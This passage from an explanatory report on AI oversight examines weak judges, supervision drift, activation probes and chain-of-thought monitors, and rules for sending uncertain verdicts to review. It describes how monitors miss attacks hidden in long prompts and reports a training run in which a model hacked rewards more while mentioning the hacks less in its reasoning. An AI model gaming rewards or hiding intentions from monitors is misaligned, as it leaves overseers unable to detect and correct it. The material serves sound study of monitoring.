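|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 50 | 90 |
| Right answers that the judge passes | 50 | 70 |
| Wrong answers that the judge passes | 21 | 7 |
| Score from the judge | 71 | 77 |

The judge reduces a difference of 40 points to 6. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found this pattern in real judges, which overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. The judge's errors do more harm if a developer trains on the answers it passes. On the 30 questions that the judge gets wrong, it rejects all 20 of the stronger model's right answers and passes 7 of its 10 wrong ones, so every answer it labels "right" on those questions is wrong.

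Real judges' accuracy still depends on their ability, even though they don't always work by comparing answers. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) first recorded which responses a model could improve without a user's feedback. The same model then compared responses that a smaller model had written with and without the feedback. It preferred the response written with feedback in 87.7% of cases where it could have made the improvement without that feedback, and in 72.2% of cases where it could not.

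Comparisons also get harder when answers are close in quality. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), inconsistency scores were roughly three times as high on hard comparisons as on easy ones.

Weak supervisors can make the opposite error when they judge proofs. In *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025), two weaker judges gave proofs higher marks than a stronger judge did. A proof has no short final answer to compare, so a judge that misses a flaw may pass the proof. The stronger judge also applied stricter criteria, which may explain some of the difference. The judges mostly agreed on the models' ranking, so the weaker ones might be valid for ranking models but not for deciding which proofs are correct enough to train on.

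### Supervision drift

Weak labels can also lose their value because the relation between the inputs and the labels changes. Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift*, call this supervision drift. It occurs between two contexts $c$ and $c'$ if

$$P(y \mid x, c) \neq P(y \mid x, c')$$

where $x$ is the input and $y$ is the weak label. In the terms used here, it is a relation shift that affects the labels.

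They measured it in human cells carrying Cas13d, a tool that cuts chosen RNA molecules and leaves the DNA unchanged. They could not directly observe how well the tool had worked, so they used a proxy: a score for each of about 252,000 RNA transcripts, based on how the transcript's level changed between day 2 and day 7 in one cell type. Models then had to predict this score from the transcript's level on a single day.

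The researchers kept the scores fixed and changed only the measurements the models received. As a check, they recomputed the scores so that no test transcript had contributed to its own label. The table gives results for a linear model. An $R^2$ of 0 means the model predicts no better than always guessing the average.

| Trained on → tested on | $R^2$ | Rank correlation | Rank correlation, recomputed scores |
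|---|---|---|---|
| Day 2 → day 2, same cell type | 0.356 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Day 2 → day 2, different cell type | 0.331 | 0.40 | −0.21 |
| Day 2 → day 7, same cell type | −0.145 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

With the original scores, the model worked almost as well across cell types but failed completely on day 7. More flexible models failed too. A transcript's level correlated with its score at −0.47 on day 2 but −0.001 on day 7, so the relation the models had learned no longer held.

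The evidence that time poses a special problem is weaker than it looks, because the model also failed across cell types when the scores were recomputed. Part of the original relation may also come from the arithmetic, since subtracting the day 2 level tends to give low scores to transcripts with high day 2 levels. The study covers one data set and gives no error bars.

A similar drift could affect an AI supervisor. Suppose older chatbots checked their arithmetic mostly in solutions they got right, and a supervisor learned to pass solutions that contained a check. A newer chatbot checks every solution, so a check no longer distinguishes right solutions from wrong ones.

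Shoeibi and colleagues suggest comparing how strongly each feature correlates with the weak labels in different contexts, which requires no correct labels. That test would miss the problem with the chatbot because the supervisor produces the weak labels. The supervisor would keep passing solutions with checks, and its labels would depend on its inputs in the same way as before. The developer would need some labels from another source to see that the relation between the supervisor's labels and the right answers had changed.

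### Eliciting what the student already knows

Burns and colleagues took a more optimistic view of weak supervision, suggesting that weak labels might bring out concepts the student had already learned in pretraining. A model that has read millions of good translations may only need to learn that a developer wants accurate translations, and labels with many mistakes could be enough to teach it that.

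Awano and Suzuki prove a version of this for small neural networks. They assume that pretraining has narrowed the task to a space of $s$ dimensions, and that weak labels are needed only to find the right direction within it. The student then needs roughly $s^{3/2}$ labelled examples, regardless of how many dimensions the full input has. For $s = 100$, that is about 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Under further conditions, the student also keeps its other skills.

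The proof requires the supervisor's error to be at most about $1/\sqrt{s}$ and almost all the training examples to concern the intended task. Outside the supervisor's validated domain, nobody knows whether its error is that small. Even if both conditions hold, the proof does not guarantee that the student's error will be lower than the supervisor's. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds that in linear regression, the student is unaffected by the supervisor's noise in features the student doesn't learn, but reproduces the supervisor's errors one for one in the features it does learn. The student is also limited by anything the supervisor cannot represent.

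Elicitation can also bring out the wrong concept. If a supervisor approves both accurate translations and fluent but inaccurate ones, its labels may fit "fluent" better than "accurate". A student that knows both concepts could learn to apply either one.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested how easily this happens with methods that use either no labels or labels only for much easier tasks. They did not test weak-to-strong training itself. In one test, Llama models had to identify correct solutions to school maths problems. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution, accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points with most methods. In another test, the models had to label political statements as true or false. With almost every method, the labels matched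 the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

Some results were much better. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on a 70-billion-parameter model's activations, using only statements about which of two numbers was larger. The probe then separated safe computer commands from malicious ones with an AUROC of 0.87. The same method reached only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter model. No method did well across all the tests, and the methods' confidence scores were little help in deciding when to trust them. Confidence was about as high on political opinions, which have no correct label, as on maths solutions.

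A student also cannot guess an arbitrary preference. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which the better of two poems was defined as the one that mentioned the sun. The model was told only to pick the better poem, and the paper's method did no better than chance. A weak supervisor's labels could have conveyed the rule, but only if the supervisor knew it.

These researchers found the failures because they had the correct labels. Canavan and colleagues warn that where nobody can provide such labels, a method may keep failing unnoticed until it causes serious harm.

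## Monitors facing new inputs and changed models

A monitor often has an easier job than a weak supervisor, because noticing that a program copies passwords takes less skill than writing the program. But a monitor's reliability depends on the system it watches, and users may send that system new kinds of input or developers may retrain it. After retraining, familiar-looking text may no longer mean what it used to. How much either change affects a monitor depends on what the monitor reads.

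### Text, activations and written reasoning

A text classifier reads the watched model's input or output. It can be a small model trained on labelled examples, or a general language model instructed to judge whether a text is harmful. A general language model handles varied inputs better, but if it is as capable as the watched model, it can double the cost of every conversation.

A probe takes the watched model's activations as input. The simplest kind multiplies each activation value by a learned weight, sums the results to score each token, and averages the scores. Probes need very little extra computation because the watched model has to compute its activations anyway.

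Other monitors read the chain of thought, the text in which many models work through a problem before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why this text can reveal intentions that the final answer hides. During reinforcement learning, developers usually grade only the answer, so the reasoning changes only in ways that help produce a better-graded answer. Training therefore puts no direct pressure on the model to omit a plan to cheat from its reasoning.

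### From short prompts to a million tokens

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to monitor Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, for requests for help with cyberattacks. The training data contained short prompts and multi-turn conversations. But users also paste in whole codebases, so the researchers tested the probes on prompts of around 900,000 tokens, some with a harmful request before, after or in the middle of the code.

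Averaging a probe's scores over all tokens fails when a long prompt contains a short harmful request. Suppose a probe gives each token of a harmful request a score of 5 and every other token −1, and flags a prompt if the average is above 0. A 50-token request in a 200-token prompt produces an average of 0.5, so the probe flags the prompt. In a 900,000-token prompt, the same request produces an average of −0.9997, so the probe does not flag it.

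An attention probe takes a weighted average, with more weight on tokens that look relevant. If each token of the request gets 1,000 times the weight of any other token, the request has 99.7% of the total weight in the short prompt but only 5% in the long one. The average for the long prompt is then about −0.7, and the probe still misses the attack.

Taking the highest token score avoids this dilution, but it gives a long prompt more chances to cause a false alarm. If each harmless token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless prompt triggers an alarm 0.2% of the time if it has 200 tokens and almost always if it has 900,000.

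Kramár and colleagues tried several designs between these extremes. Their MultiMax probe scores each token under several rules, takes the highest score under each rule, and adds those scores together. Their rolling attention probe computes a weighted average within every window of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest average, so one odd token has less influence. They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that automatically writes and improves programs, to search for new designs. The table compares these probes with two Gemini models used as text classifiers.

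| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | False alarms, harmless multi-turn security talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% | 4.9% |
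| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 7.8% | 3.3% |
| Rolling attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
| AlphaEvolve's probe | 9.7% | 4.8% | 32.1% | 1.7% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reading text | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 0.2% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% | 19.7% |

A developer who tested the attention probe only on short prompts would have expected it to miss one attack in ten, but it missed almost nine in ten in long prompts. The smaller text classifier also missed more than half of the attacks in long prompts. Training on long prompts solved the problem for the attention probe but made training 22 times as expensive.

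The rolling attention probe did nearly as well without any long training prompts, probably because it uses ten-token windows, which look much the same in long prompts as in short ones. A longer prompt just contains more of them. Developers can sometimes avoid extrapolating by building a monitor that ignores the feature that has changed.

This works less well when a harmful purpose emerges over several turns of a conversation, perhaps because no short window contains it. Every probe in the table missed at least a quarter of these attacks, even though the training data included multi-turn conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed fewer but raised false alarms on a fifth of the harmless security conversations. The percentages in that last column are all multiples of 1/61, so the test set apparently had only 61 such conversations, and each one changes the figure by 1.6 points.

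The paper also gives each monitor an overall error that weights false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. By that measure, the attention probe (3.5%) looks slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (3.7%). But the attention probe misses 88% of attacks in long prompts, which the overall figures don't show.

Validation could not fully identify the best probe either. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest error on a validation set of short prompts. On the test data, another version often did much better. Choosing a better design helped far more than choosing among versions of the same design. Typical results varied widely across rolling, MultiMax and other probes. The best design's median version had a weighted error of 0.025, compared with 0.064 for the plain average. The best few designs were too close to rank.

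### Good ranking and a poor threshold

A year earlier, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) had found in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* that probes generalise well. They trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. GPT-4o wrote all the training conversations. The researchers tested the probes on six other collections, most of them written by people, including medical records, conversations about mental health and requests meant to provoke harmful answers.

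McKenzie and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, which here is the chance that a high-stakes conversation scores higher than a low-stakes one. Their attention probe was trained only on text generated by GPT-4o, but it averaged more than 0.95 on four development datasets. On the test data, probes did about as well as language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters while using roughly a millionth of the compute.

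These results are compatible with the failures on long prompts, partly because AUROC measures only how well the scores rank harmful conversations above harmless ones, and a working monitor also needs a threshold. Suppose a probe's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for harmless conversations and 2.33 for harmful ones. Its AUROC is 0.95. If the operator allows false alarms on 1% of harmless conversations, the threshold has to be 2.33, and the probe catches only half of the harmful ones.

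Suppose a new format lowers every score by 2 points. The order is unchanged, so the AUROC is still 0.95, but at the old threshold the probe catches only 2% of harmful conversations. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best language model caught 55%. They concluded that neither monitor should be used alone where false alarms directly affect users.

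The two studies also looked for different kinds of evidence. Whether a conversation is high-stakes usually depends on all of it, and McKenzie and colleagues got their best results from probes that average over every token. Probes that take the highest score generally did worse. Kramár and colleagues were looking for a single request in a large amount of code, where averaging failed and taking the highest score worked. A probe design that works on one kind of unfamiliar input can therefore fail on another.

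McKenzie and colleagues' tests were easier in some ways, too. GPT-4o rated the test conversations on a ten-point scale, and the researchers removed those it rated near the middle or labelled with low confidence. Their own labels agreed well with GPT-4o's on the samples they checked. They also balanced the collections so that half of the conversations were high-stakes. If only one in a thousand were high-stakes, a million conversations would include 1,000 of them. At the rates above, the probe would catch 430 of these and raise 9,990 false alarms, so about 4% of its alarms would be correct.

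Adding just 32 labelled conversations from a new collection to the probe's training data raised its AUROC on the rest of that collection. With more of them, the probe outperformed a 70-billion-parameter language model that had only been given instructions. The synthetic conversations remained useful even when the researchers added 256 real ones.

### Recognising hard problems instead of wrong programs

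Campos and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's verdict on a program was right, but these failed on new kinds of task. Probes they trained to predict whether the program itself would pass its tests did better. The table gives AUROCs for Qwen3-Coder-30B on practical programming tasks, with monitors fitted either on other practical tasks or on competition problems.

| Signal and question | Fitted on practical tasks | Fitted on competition problems |
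|---|---|---|
| Probe: is the verdict right? | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Probe: will the program pass? | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Model's stated probability: is the verdict right? | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Model's stated probability: will the program pass? | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The probability that the model gave to "this program is correct" did about as well as the transferred probe on practical tasks. Its score fell by less than 0.01 for each of the two models tested when the programming language changed. The ordinary probe's score fell by 0.09 for Qwen3-Coder and 0.17 for gpt-oss-20b.

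However, much of the performance that survived came from recognising hard problems. For example, suppose that nine of ten programs written for an easy problem are correct, but only one of ten written for a hard problem is. A monitor that gives all the programs for the easy problem the same high score, and all those for the hard problem the same low score, has an AUROC of 0.90 over the twenty programs, even though it can't tell a correct program from an incorrect one for the same problem.

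Campos and colleagues also compared programs written for the same problem. After a change of language, the AUROC was 0.58 to 0.64 within problems and 0.67 to 0.81 when they pooled all the programs. Such a monitor can help an engineer decide which problems need more testing, but it is poor at choosing among several programs for one problem, which the pooled figure alone would not show.

The researchers also copied a small part of the activations from one judgement into another to see whether the verdict would change. In some layers of gpt-oss-20b, this changed the verdict as intended more than 90% of the time. But when the programming language was different, probes that read the same part of those layers predicted whether the verdict was right only slightly better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.58.

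### Retraining the watched model

A monitor's test results may also stop applying when developers retrain the watched model, even if users send the same prompts as before. This can be a relation shift, because the same signal may now mean something different.

Probes are vulnerable to changes in the model they monitor because their weights are fitted to one particular model's activations. Suppose a probe relies on an activation value that is high in version 4 of an agent whenever a user asks for help breaking into a computer. Retraining might move that information elsewhere and leave the value responding to any mention of networks. The probe would then give the same prompt a different score. A domain check on the prompt's text would find nothing unusual. A check on the activations might detect a large change, but it could miss one in which the values stay within their old range and mean something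 else. A probe may well remain usable after light retraining, but error rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash can't establish that the probe will work on its successor.

A text classifier that reads only users' prompts is less exposed to retraining of the watched model, because retraining doesn't change the prompts. But the correct label for a prompt can still change. If the classifier is meant to flag requests that would lead to serious harm, a request for an attack program may be low-risk while the watched model can't write one that works, and high-risk once a new version can.

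Monitors that read the chain of thought depend most directly on the watched model, because they need it to write down what it is doing. They depend on its monitorability, which the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Monitorability is therefore partly a property of the watched model, and developers can alter it without changing the monitor.

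### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Google observed such a change during training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Reward hacking means earning a high grade without doing the task properly, such as by changing a test so that a faulty program passes.

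Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the course of training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacking cases in which the model did not mention the hack rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

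Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 solutions initially contain a hack, that hacking itself rises by 26%, and that honest solutions never mention hacking. The monitor catches every hack the model mentions and no others.

| Per 1,000 solutions | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Hacks mentioned, so caught | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned, so missed | 11 | 46 |
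| Chance of a hack if the reasoning mentions none | 1.2% | 5.0% |

The number of missed hacks quadruples, but the number of alarms falls by a tenth, which an operator could easily mistake for an improvement. An operator who counted only suspicious words would be even more reassured, because those fall by 61%. The last row shows the relation shift. Reasoning that doesn't mention hacking looks the same at both times, but by the end it is four times as likely to accompany a hack. Someone has to check solutions by another method to see this change.

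Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from the grading process. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout that run's training. This supports the explanation that pressure on the reasoning reduced the mentions, although the comparison covers only two runs.

### Models that need to write less

The chain of thought can become less informative even if developers never penalise it. A monitor can rely on it most when the watched model cannot do a task without writing down intermediate steps. If a model can plan only a few minutes' worth of human work without writing, any longer plan should leave some trace. *Monitoring Monitorability* is consistent with this. In its tests, monitors that read the chain of thought outperformed those that saw only actions, and longer chains of thought were typically easier to monitor.

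AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind it, adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

One of its tests used mathematics problems and measured their difficulty by how long a strong competition student would need. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

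A separate estimate using a wider range of tasks gave a similar result. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, the task length at which Astra succeeds half the time without written reasoning is probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly every task in the test. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. A developer who had planned to retest monitors on that schedule would have been years late.

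Models have also gained more control over what they write in their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treated the lack of such control as reassuring. 凤凰网科技 reports that by December, AISI found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. A monitor's developers may not know that the model it watches has this ability. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more of it than any current model, but nobody knew at its release because the benchmark for measuring it didn't exist yet.

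These tests measure what models can do, not what they usually do. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its steps may still write them out, and AISI's tests of control used explicit instructions. AISI gave no figures for how often models leave things out in ordinary use. The results therefore undermine an assumption behind older monitor tests but don't show how much any monitor's miss rate has risen.

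OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how the way developers build models affects monitorability. Its researchers measured how well models can reason without writing and how well they can control their written reasoning, and they call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability. Models could do more reasoning without writing if their base model was better at predicting text, or with some changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over their written reasoning.

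These are ordinary ways of making a model more capable. A developer could avoid Google's mistake, leave the monitor unchanged and see no change in users' requests, but still release a new version whose chain of thought is weaker evidence than before. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor in this way as they become more capable, which is a reason to retest a monitor after each major update.

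Training can also improve monitorability. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) started with three models whose written reasoning had become a poor guide to their behaviour. They trained the models further to increase the mutual information between reasoning and output, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. This method needs no labelled examples of bad behaviour. It restored most or all of the lost monitorability, and in models without the problem it helped both chain-of-thought monitors and probes predict unsafe behaviour. But the extra training also changes the monitored model, so a developer still has to measure the monitor's error rate on the new version.

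## What to do with a case outside the domain

When a domain check flags a case, someone has to decide what to do with the supervisor's verdict. NASA's modelling standard allows a project to use results from outside the domain of validation only if it warns which limit it exceeded, by how much, and how this affects the results. For the *Columbia* analysis, the warning would have been that the foam was 400 times larger than anything tested and that the predicted depth could be wrong in either direction. Reports to decision-makers must also warn of violated assumptions and unexplained error messages, with at least a rough estimate of their effect.

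The OECD framework is stricter. If a substance is clearly outside a model's domain, assessors should normally set the prediction aside unless there is a good reason to use it, such as when no experiment is technically possible but a regulator still needs a number. If a substance is near the edge of the domain, or its relation to the domain is unclear, the assessor decides by looking at how reliable the prediction is, including how well the model does on similar substances with known results.

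The two rules probably differ because a regulator can usually ask for an experiment, while a flight manager may have to decide with whatever information is available. If a reward model returns "7.2, outside domain", a training program will ignore the warning and use the 7.2 unless developers have programmed it to do something else. Most supervisor models therefore need a rule specifying what happens when a case is flagged as outside the domain.

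### Chow's rule

The usual rule comes from papers that C. K. Chow published in 1957 and 1970. Suppose a verdict has a probability $p$ of being wrong, a wrong verdict costs $E$, and a review costs $R$ and always finds the right answer. Accepting the verdict costs $pE$ on average, and passing the case on costs $R$. Passing it on is therefore cheaper when

$$pE > R, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{R}{E}$$

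If an error costs $E = 100$ and a review costs $R = 5$, the operator should send every case whose probability of error $p$ is above $R/E$, or 5%, to a reviewer. If reviewers are wrong with probability $q$, sending a case to review costs $R + qE$ on average, and the condition becomes $p - q > R/E$.

The review cost can vary from case to case, as in the version of the rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). A proof that costs 50 to check is worth passing on for review only if the verdict has more than a 50% chance of being wrong. The operator doesn't need to know $p$ exactly, only which side of the limit it falls on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if $R/E$ is 0.2, the decision is the same whether a verdict has an 88% or a 96% chance of being right.

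A monitor can make two kinds of mistake, and one can do more harm than the other. Suppose we assign a loss of 1,000 to letting a harmful command run, 20 to blocking a harmless one, and 5 to a review. If a command is harmful with probability $m$, the expected loss is $1{,}000m$ from running it and $20(1-m)$ from blocking it. Review has the lowest expected loss when $m$ is between 0.5% and 75%. Below that range the monitor should let the command run, and above it the monitor should block the command without review.

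### An error estimate from the wrong cases

Chow's rule gives the lowest cost only if $p$ is the true probability of error, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that nobody knows this exactly in practice. A calibrated judge can estimate it closely inside the validated domain, but the estimate may be far off outside it. The judge that had learned to favour longer answers was 99.8% confident when one answer was 600 tokens longer. This implies a 0.2% chance of error and an expected cost of 0.2, so the rule accepts the verdict. If such verdicts are wrong 40% of the time, each one costs 40 on average, eight times the cost of a review.

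*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, where a model withholds an answer because the case is a close call, from novelty rejection, where it does so because it has seen little or nothing like the case. Chow's rule handles close calls well, because a good judge gives them probabilities near 50%. It handles novel cases only if something other than the judge's confidence raises the estimate of $p$.

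*Removable Defects* (2026) cites a related theorem that when a model can represent only a limited range of rules, the best set of cases to pass on is generally not the set on which its confidence is lowest. The paper concludes that the detector should be a separate function. A domain check is one such function, but the distance it measures is not a probability of error. To use Chow's rule on flagged cases, an operator needs the measured error rate for those cases.

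The estimate can also go wrong when only the mix of answers changes. For the judge that approves 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, 18% of approved answers are wrong if half of all answers are right, but 47% are wrong if only a fifth are right. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* warns about methods that assume this error rate will stay the same, since developers often calibrate on a different mix of answers from the one they later evaluate. An operator who allows at most 5% of approved answers to be wrong would review them in both settings. If the limit were 30%, relying on the 18% figure would lead the operator to accept verdicts that should be reviewed.

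### Accepting fewer verdicts

Selective prediction means accepting a model's verdict only when its confidence is above a threshold. Coverage is the share of verdicts accepted, and selective risk is the error rate among them. A risk–coverage curve shows how the error rate changes as the threshold loosens. For example, suppose a judge returns 1,000 verdicts:

| Verdicts accepted | Coverage | Errors among them | Selective risk |
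|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident 500 | 50% | 10 | 2% |
| Most confident 800 | 80% | 40 | 5% |
| All 1,000 | 100% | 120 | 12% |

If confidence had nothing to do with accuracy, the risk would be about 12% at every coverage, and withholding verdicts would gain nothing.

If an operator wants at most 10% errors, the loosest threshold that meets this target on some labelled cases may do so by luck. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, therefore require a safety margin. They start with the strictest threshold and loosen it step by step. At each step they compute an upper bound on the error rate from the number of errors among the accepted cases, and they stop before the bound exceeds the target. With 100 accepted cases, a 10% target and 90% certainty, at most five may be wrong.

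*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses a looser condition. Each right verdict among the accepted labelled cases subtracts 0.1 from a running total, each wrong one adds 0.9, and the total must be −1 or lower. This allows nine errors among 100 accepted cases. The conditions differ because the methods offer different guarantees. Jung and colleagues' threshold meets the target for at least 90% of the calibration sets an operator might draw, while SCOPE's meets it on average over all of them, so any particular threshold may miss the target.

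SCOPE also shows each pair of answers to the judge in both orders and averages the probabilities, so a judge that picks an answer only because it comes first ends up near 50%. The table shows the results for two of the four judges that Badshah and colleagues tested, with a target error rate of 10%. The error rate among accepted verdicts averaged between 9.7% and 9.9%.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B: errors on all cases | Coverage | Llama-3.1-70B: errors on all cases | Coverage |
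|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 26.9% | 24.6% | 24.5% | 54.3% |
| RewardBench | 24.3% | 59.4% | 13.4% | 93.5% |
| Chatbot Arena | 24.9% | 43.0% | 19.8% | 58.3% |

On MT-Bench the two judges had almost the same overall error rate, but the larger one could keep more than twice as many verdicts because its confidence better separated right verdicts from wrong ones. The share kept also depends heavily on the target error rate. When Badshah and colleagues lowered the target to 5%, the smaller judge kept only 1.8% of its MT-Bench verdicts.

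Similar methods exist for other kinds of judging. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends the guarantees from two answers to many, which best-of-n sampling requires. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) ranks the majority verdicts of panels by a risk score. On three benchmarks, the error rate rose steadily from the lowest-risk fifth of verdicts to the highest-risk fifth.

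### Passing cases to a stronger judge

An operator can pass the case to another judge instead of withholding a verdict. Jung and colleagues built a cascade of three models from 2023 and 2024. Mistral-7B judged each pair first, GPT-3.5 took the pairs on which Mistral had low confidence, and GPT-4 took the pairs on which both had low confidence. If GPT-4's confidence was also low, the cascade returned no verdict. The researchers measured each model's confidence by prompting it with examples of different annotators' choices and checking how much the simulated annotators agreed.

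On chats from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 agreed with people about 78% of the time when it judged every pair. With a target of 85% agreement, the cascade judged 63.2% of pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4 made 17.5% of those judgements. When the researchers used GPT-4 alone and chose its threshold without a safety margin, it met the target in 54% of splits.

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea with current models in *JEV-as-a-Judge*. JEV is a commercial judge that returns only a probability for each possible verdict. It costs about 4 cents per 1,000 judgements, compared with about $12 for GPT-6 Astra. The researchers accepted JEV's verdict when its confidence was at least 90% and otherwise used GPT-6's. On 1,610 pairs of answers, this method sent 31% to GPT-6 and was right 93.4% of the time. GPT-6 alone was right 92.5% of the time and cost more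 than twice as much. The combination could be more accurate than GPT-6 alone because the two judges made different mistakes, and most of JEV's mistakes were verdicts with low confidence.

The next step need not be a different model. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) tests a method that sends uncertain cases to a second mode of evaluation and withholds a verdict only if they remain unresolved. The method produced more verdicts than withholding them immediately, and its error rate stayed within the target in every configuration tested.

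### Guarantees on new kinds of case

All these guarantees assume that new cases are exchangeable with the labelled ones, and a flag from a domain check puts that assumption in doubt. Some changes do little harm. Jung and colleagues set their thresholds on answers from one group of chatbots and tested them on answers from another. The thresholds still met the target more than 90% of the time, with slightly lower coverage, but both groups had answered the same sort of questions from the same website.

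*SHIFT-JEV* tested larger changes, including new subjects, longer lists of options and reworded labels. It set thresholds for a 10% error rate using familiar data and two unfamiliar collections, then applied them to nine other collections in three training runs each. The table compares three rules on two Qwen3 models.

| Rule | Small model: tests over 10% errors | Coverage | Larger model: tests over 10% errors | Coverage |
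|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the highest probability | 15 of 27 | 43% | 5 of 27 | 56% |
| Threshold on a learned risk score | 5 of 27 | 38% | 3 of 27 | 56% |
| Stricter of two thresholds, one from familiar and one from unfamiliar data | 3 of 27 | 33% | 2 of 27 | 53% |

The learned score also used the number of options and the gap between the top two. The strictest rule had the fewest failures, but the researchers found it while analysing their results and say it needs confirming.

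No confidence threshold could have made the small model reliable on two of the collections, banking questions and financial news, because even the most confident 5% of its verdicts were wrong 30% to 60% of the time. When the researchers removed the right answer from the list of options, so that every verdict was wrong, their full method still accepted about 60% of them. On the shifted collections, the method never exceeded a 5% target, but only because it withheld nearly every verdict.

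Li and colleagues found that a threshold could fail when only the proportions of familiar tasks changed. They used 96 labelled pairs to choose a threshold for a cascade from JEV to GPT-5.6. Only 32 of those pairs came from JudgeBench, a set of hard questions about maths, code and logic. The cascade scored 0.8 points higher than GPT-5.6 on ordinary preferences but 4.8 points lower on JudgeBench. For two new sets of hard problems, they used 100 labels from each set to choose thresholds with a safety margin. The cascade then matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly, but it sent GPT-6 74% of the pairs and saved only a quarter of the cost.

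### When there are too many cases to review

Chow's rule treats each case separately and assumes that a reviewer is always free. Suppose a domain check flags 800 cases, 20% of the supervisor's verdicts on them are wrong, a wrong verdict costs 100, and a review costs 5. The 20% error rate is above the rule's limit of 5% (5/100), so the rule sends all 800 cases to review, at a total cost of 4,000. But the reviewers have time for only 300. Holding the other 500 would cost 8 per case in delayed or abandoned work. The table assumes that review is perfect and that the reviewers pick their 300 cases at random.

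| Plan | Cost of reviews | Cost of wrong verdicts | Cost of holding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept all 800 | 0 | 16,000 | 0 | 16,000 |
| Review 300, accept 500 | 1,500 | 10,000 | 0 | 11,500 |
| Hold all 800 | 0 | 0 | 6,400 | 6,400 |
| Review 300, hold 500 | 1,500 | 0 | 4,000 | 5,500 |

Most of the saving comes from not acting on unreviewed verdicts. Holding every case, with no reviewers, costs only slightly more than half as much as reviewing 300 cases and accepting the supervisor's verdicts on the rest.

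Holding a case is better than accepting the verdict whenever the chance of error is above 8/100, or 8%. A good ranking of the cases by risk can therefore change the best plan. If the riskiest 300 contained 130 of the 160 errors, only 6% of the other 500 verdicts would be wrong. Accepting those 500 would result in a loss of 3,000, and the total loss would fall to 4,500.

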